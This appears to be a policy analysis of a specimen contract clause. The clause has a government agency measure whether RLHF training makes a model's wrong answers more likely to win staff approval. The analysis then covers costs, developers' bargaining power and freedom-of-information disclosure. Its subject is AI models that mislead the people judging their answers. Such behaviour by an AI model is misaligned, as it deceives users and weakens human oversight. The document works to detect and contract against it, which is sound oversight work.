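> **(a) Versions.** Before the agency first uses the model, and within 30 days after any retraining, the contractor shall give the agency access to fixed copies of the delivered version and of the last version before any training on human ratings or on scores that imitate them. **(b) Task set.** The agency shall draw 2,300 questions at random from its staff's work, remove personal information and put them to both versions. The contractor shall not see the questions before the test ends. **(c) Judgments.** Experts with no time limit shall decide whether each answer is wrong, and a second expert shall re-check every answer that the first marks as wrong. Agency staff shall have ten minutes to approve or reject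 each answer. Neither group shall know which version produced an answer, and no member of staff shall judge two answers to the same question. **(d) Result.** The agency shall calculate the share of wrong answers that staff approve for each version. It shall also calculate 95% confidence intervals for both rates and for the difference between them, allowing for the fact that each person judges many answers. **(e) Remedy.** If the whole interval for the difference shows that the delivered version's rate is more than five percentage points higher, the contractor shall, within 60 days, fix the fault, supply a version without it or give users a specific warning. **(f) Access.** The agency, its inspector general and the contractor may see the full result. The agency may publish the rates, the intervals and a description of the method, and the contractor shall not treat these as confidential. Nobody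 shall publish the questions or the contractor's instructions to raters.

If the model answered 20% of the 2,300 questions wrongly before training and 18% after it, there would be 460 and 414 wrong answers. If staff approved 30% of the wrong answers before training and 45% after it, the approval rate would rise by 15 percentage points. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of rises reasonably consistent with the data, of about 8.6 to 21.4 points. Allowing for repeated judgments by the same people would widen the interval somewhat. If the whole interval still lay above five points, the developer would have to act.

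Experts would supply about 5,500 labels, including the re-checks, for roughly $550,000 at $100 each. Staff would spend about 770 hours judging the answers. That is a lot for one agency, but GSA could run the test once for all agencies with similar work. Hickok lists six vendors on USAI.gov, the government's shared AI platform. The labels for testing one model from each would cost about $3.3 million.

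The evaluators here are the agency's staff, not the people whose ratings trained the model. The rate at which the model misleads them is therefore a better measure of the agency's own risk than of how often the model misleads the developer's raters.

### Whether a developer would agree

A developer's willingness to meet the government's conditions depends on how much government business it could lose. In 2025, the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if the department spent the full amount in one year, it would equal 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Some of the work under these contracts may also involve national security systems, which M-26-04 exempts.

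Civilian deals have brought AI developers almost no revenue. Hickok reports that xAI charges $0.42 per agency for Grok and that OpenAI's contract, which ran until August 2026, cost $1. Companies presumably accept such prices to win users and later contracts, so an agency's leverage comes mostly from the prospect of future sales.

Suppose the example developer earns a 30% profit on government contracts and must pay $950,000 for the audit. If its 45% rate became public, it would lose another $20 million elsewhere.

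| Who sees the rate | Expected cost to the developer | Smallest contract worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| The agency, with no risk of a leak | $0.95 million | $3.2 million |
| The agency, with a 10% chance of a leak | $2.95 million | $9.8 million |
| Everyone | $20.95 million | $69.8 million |

An agency that offers confidentiality can therefore get the rate with a much smaller contract. The example leaves out the risk that a plaintiff later uses the result against the company.

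Agencies often buy a model through a reseller, such as a cloud platform or a company that builds the model into other software, and this weakens their position further. Vought acknowledges that what an agency can learn then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. A reseller can't run the full audit because it doesn't have the model's pre-RLHF version, and a reseller with a $5 million contract can hardly pay the developer enough to provide it.

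GSA's clause holds the company that signs the contract responsible even if it doesn't control the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) advises such companies to write information-sharing duties into their agreements with suppliers. But the clause passes requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer whose model runs entirely on someone else's computers might escape them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, commenting on the June draft, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another company's model. Companies also warned that they might have to sell to the government outside GSA.

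Each leading developer has bargaining power because there are so few of them. If five could do the work and each had a 20% chance of accepting the test, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bidder would be 67%. The chance of two or more, which the agency would need for competition, would be 26%. Their decisions probably wouldn't be independent, because each would prefer that none of them accepted. An agency that made the rate a scoring factor instead of requiring the test could keep all five in the competition, and a developer that wanted to beat its rivals would have a reason to take the test even if the others refused.

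### What freedom-of-information law could release

Anyone can request an agency's records under the federal Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may withhold confidential commercial information it obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential if a company customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A false approval rate that a developer submitted on those terms would probably qualify. To withhold it, the agency must also reasonably foresee that release would cause harm.

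If the agency's own staff ran the test, a requester would have a better argument for disclosure, because the exemption covers information obtained from outside the federal government. The developer could reply that the result reveals information about an unreleased version of its model. Part (f) of the specimen term avoids this dispute by settling in advance that the rates are not confidential.

If the rate appears only in a contractor's proposal, a separate statute bars the agency from releasing it under the Act unless the contract sets out or incorporates the proposal. An agency also can't release a record it doesn't have, so a developer could prevent release by showing officials the rate on its own website without giving them a copy. The contract should require the developer to deliver the rate to the agency so that it can be requested under the Act.

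The Act doesn't apply to private buyers. If a bank obtained a developer's rate under a confidentiality agreement, the public would probably learn it only if someone leaked it, a lawsuit revealed it or the developer published it.
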